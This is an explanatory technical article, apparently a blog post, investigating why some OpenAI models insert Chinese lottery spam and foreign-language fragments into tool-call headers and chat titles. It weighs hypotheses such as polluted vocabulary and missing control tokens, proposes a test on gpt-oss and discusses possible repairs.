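| Data format: "json" | json | json |
| Control token before the content | a line break | missing |
| Content | a complete command that asks for the date | another header |

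The Armenian word մեկնաբանություն means "commentary" and appears where "commentary" belongs. The lottery phrase appears directly before "json", where a control token belongs. The model seems to have produced a nearly complete tool call but replaced its control tokens with other text. Without those tokens, the software couldn't recognize the start of the call, so the whole header ended up in the visible answer, after a Japanese sentence asking whether a test plan was acceptable.

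This comparison is an inference, because neither log contains token identifiers and OpenAI has not confirmed that these Codex models use exactly the published format. The January fragment repeats the pattern: nine of its 12 headers have a foreign phrase followed by "json". These are not independent cases, since each header was in the context when the model wrote the next. In the GPT-5.4 report, a Thai string meaning "read the full message" also appears where a control token belongs, directly before "analysis", the name of the channel for reasoning text.

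The January fragment also contains an invented word, వ్యాఖ్యary, which joins the Telugu word for "comment" to the last three letters of "commentary". It too appears where the channel name belongs.

In the log of 20 February, the failure began at the end of the Japanese sentence, where the model should have closed its message. The first odd token there belongs to the string "+#+#+#+#+#+", which comes before the more striking lottery phrase. The request contained 37,759 tokens, about 15% of what the model could accept, although the user who posted the log thought the fault occurred only in long conversations. The model wrote no reasoning text for that reply, and users had switched reasoning off in the GPT-5.2 telephone service and the GPT-5.4 case. This pattern may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to test.

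### Weighing the explanations

Several users suspected hacking or hidden advertising. The developer in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* found no sign of unauthorised access, no Chinese in the operator's instructions and no web search that could have brought in foreign text. The phrases also make poor advertisements, because they contain no links, break off in mid-sentence (天天中彩票不能 means roughly "win the lottery every day cannot") and appear alongside vertical tab characters and the Armenian for "commentary". An attacker would also have had to pick phrases that were already in the vocabulary. Pinheiro considers whether someone deliberately planted text in the training data, but finds no proof. A Chinese user in the Codex thread offers a more ordinary explanation, saying that online lotteries are illegal in mainland China, so their operators advertise by flooding the web with spam.

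Polluted data explains where the phrases came from. It may also explain why one slogan tends to lead to another, since the phrases appear together on spam pages. It doesn't explain why the output goes wrong in the first place, or why GPT-4.1 wasn't affected.

A failure to write control tokens explains the timing and position of the phrases much better. The reports cluster at tool calls and at the ends of messages, where control tokens belong. This failure alone doesn't explain why a lottery slogan would appear instead, because training normally pushes the scores of unused tokens very low. One possible explanation is that this push weakens as a token's probability falls. In a header, the correct control token may have 99.9999% of the probability, which leaves one part in a million for all other tokens. Training then pushes on those tokens so weakly that it barely ranks them against each other.

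Suppose a lottery phrase has 40% of that millionth and "json" has 20%. This makes no difference as long as the control token is available. If it becomes unavailable, the software scales up the remaining probabilities, so the lottery phrase has a 40% chance and "json" has 20%. At temperature zero, the model would then write the lottery phrase every time.

The control token could drop out for several reasons. Later training may have lowered its score. OpenAI's software may ban it in some situations, for example when a developer allows no tool calls but the model starts one anyway. Or an earlier error may lead the model to write a header in the middle of an ordinary answer, where control tokens never occurred in training. This may have happened on 20 February. Nothing published so far distinguishes between these explanations.

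### ifanr's title model that cannot stop

For chat titles, ifanr proposes that OpenAI uses a small, separate model that often fails to stop generating text. A 2023 record of ChatGPT's web traffic shows the site requesting the title separately from the answer, though OpenAI may have changed the system since then. Titles also often arrive before the answer and can contain gambling phrases when the answer doesn't, which suggests that a different, lighter model writes them.

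The best evidence is a title reported in the article, which appeared after a request for a comic. It began with 创建漫画 ("create comic"), continued with a Kannada word and a Chinese character, and then read "Adversarial? Wait must Chinese 1-4 words." This looks like reasoning text that ended up in the title, including part of OpenAI's instructions. Another title ended in "#+#+#+#+", nearly the same string as in the Codex log of 20 February. In both cases the sentence or title was already complete, and the model should have written a control token to end it.

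ifanr also noticed that some foreign endings fit the title:

| Title | Ending | Possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Create comic | ಚಿತ್ರ, Kannada for "picture" | A comic consists of pictures |
| Fill in education | մակարդ, the stem of the Armenian word for "level" | Level of education |
| Explain the happiness of Sisyphus | 娱乐主管, "entertainment manager" | Happiness and entertainment |

The first two are convincing. The third is weaker, because "entertainment" is a standard word in Chinese casino advertising. ifanr picked these examples from a larger collection, so some of the links may be chance. A fair test would shuffle the endings of 50 titles and ask people who read both languages to match each ending to its beginning. Guessing would give about one correct match on average.

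Apt substitutions had appeared before in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning text, and the tool calls suggest a pattern that could fit both kinds of ending. The model sometimes wrote a translation when the missing text had a meaning, as "commentary" does, but mostly wrote spam when only a control token was missing. A control token has no synonyms in other languages, so there may be nothing better to put in its place. The pattern has exceptions, such as a stray Hindi word for "struggle" in the January fragment.

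ifanr's account is weakest in explaining why the junk is so often advertising. It suggests that the model groups all unfamiliar tokens together and picks one at random, and that most of them are spam. But the 773 polluted tokens are only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random choice from the whole vocabulary would produce an advertisement about once in 260 cases. The spam tokens must therefore score unusually high at these points. Long output vectors could cause that, as they do for Chinese tokens in Qwen3-8B. The lengths quoted above for gpt-oss are for input vectors, so they don't show whether long output vectors are the cause here.

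The title theory and the tool-call theory are largely the same explanation applied to different places. In both, the model fails to produce a control token and continues with whatever scores next highest. I would put most weight on this explanation, but only OpenAI can check it on the models concerned.

 

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said how often the fault occurs, which model writes the titles, whether its software bans control tokens, or whether the spam remained in the models' training data. It also has not explained why the phrases became rarer after August. The company could answer many of these questions from its own records. Its support staff asked users in the Codex thread for request numbers, which they may be able to use to find the token identifiers and scores for a failed call.

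### An experiment on open weights

Outsiders can test the main explanations on gpt-oss. They can build several hundred ordinary tool calls in the harmony format, cut each one off just before the control token that precedes "json", and record how the model ranks every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The control token should rank first nearly every time. They can then exclude the control tokens and see what ranks highest among the remaining tokens. The same procedure works for short titles, cut off just before the token that ends the message.

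| Result after removing the control tokens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Lottery phrases and other spam rank near the top | A missing control token is enough to produce the fault |
| "json", a space or other ordinary text ranks first | The later GPT-5 models have learned something that gpt-oss has not |
| Spam ranks high, but only the tokens that the model can translate | Spam in the training data matters |
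| Spam ranks high whether or not the model can translate it | The cause lies in the output vectors more than in what the model learned about the phrases |

A further run would also remove the 773 polluted tokens. If Thai, Armenian and stray code then appear instead, the polluted vocabulary determines only what the junk looks like. The investigator should also compare the output vectors of the spam tokens with those of the control tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports a related analysis of gpt-oss-120b, listing the tokens that score highest along each of 20 main directions in its weights.

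A positive result would show that the mechanism can work in a model with this vocabulary and format, but a negative result would not rule it out in the GPT-5 models, which had different training. Researchers could go further by training a copy of gpt-oss on tool calls that are missing some control tokens and seeing whether the slogans appear.

### Repairs

Developers who use the models can reject any visible answer that contains a tool-call header, or characters from a script the task doesn't need, and send the request again. They can also limit the length of the answer so that a loop doesn't run up charges, as one did for the developer who had to restart the server. Removing unneeded restrictions on tool calls may also help. One GPT-5.4 user found a way to reduce the fault but called the method unstable.

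OpenAI could do the same for titles, checking each one and regenerating any that fail. ifanr suspects that the company already does this, since it would explain why the phrases became rarer without disappearing. Banning the 773 polluted tokens from the output would do little harm, because hardly anyone needs them. But if the control-token explanation is right, the model would write some other junk instead, and the tool call would still fail.

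A better repair would have the software allow only the few valid continuations at each point in a header. That works only once the software has detected the start of a header, and in the log of 20 February the error came before that. Preventing such errors would take further training on how to end messages and begin tool calls.

ifanr considers a clean vocabulary the only real cure, and points out that OpenAI would have to retrain its models to get one. A new vocabulary would remove the slogans, but it would not make a model stop at the right place.
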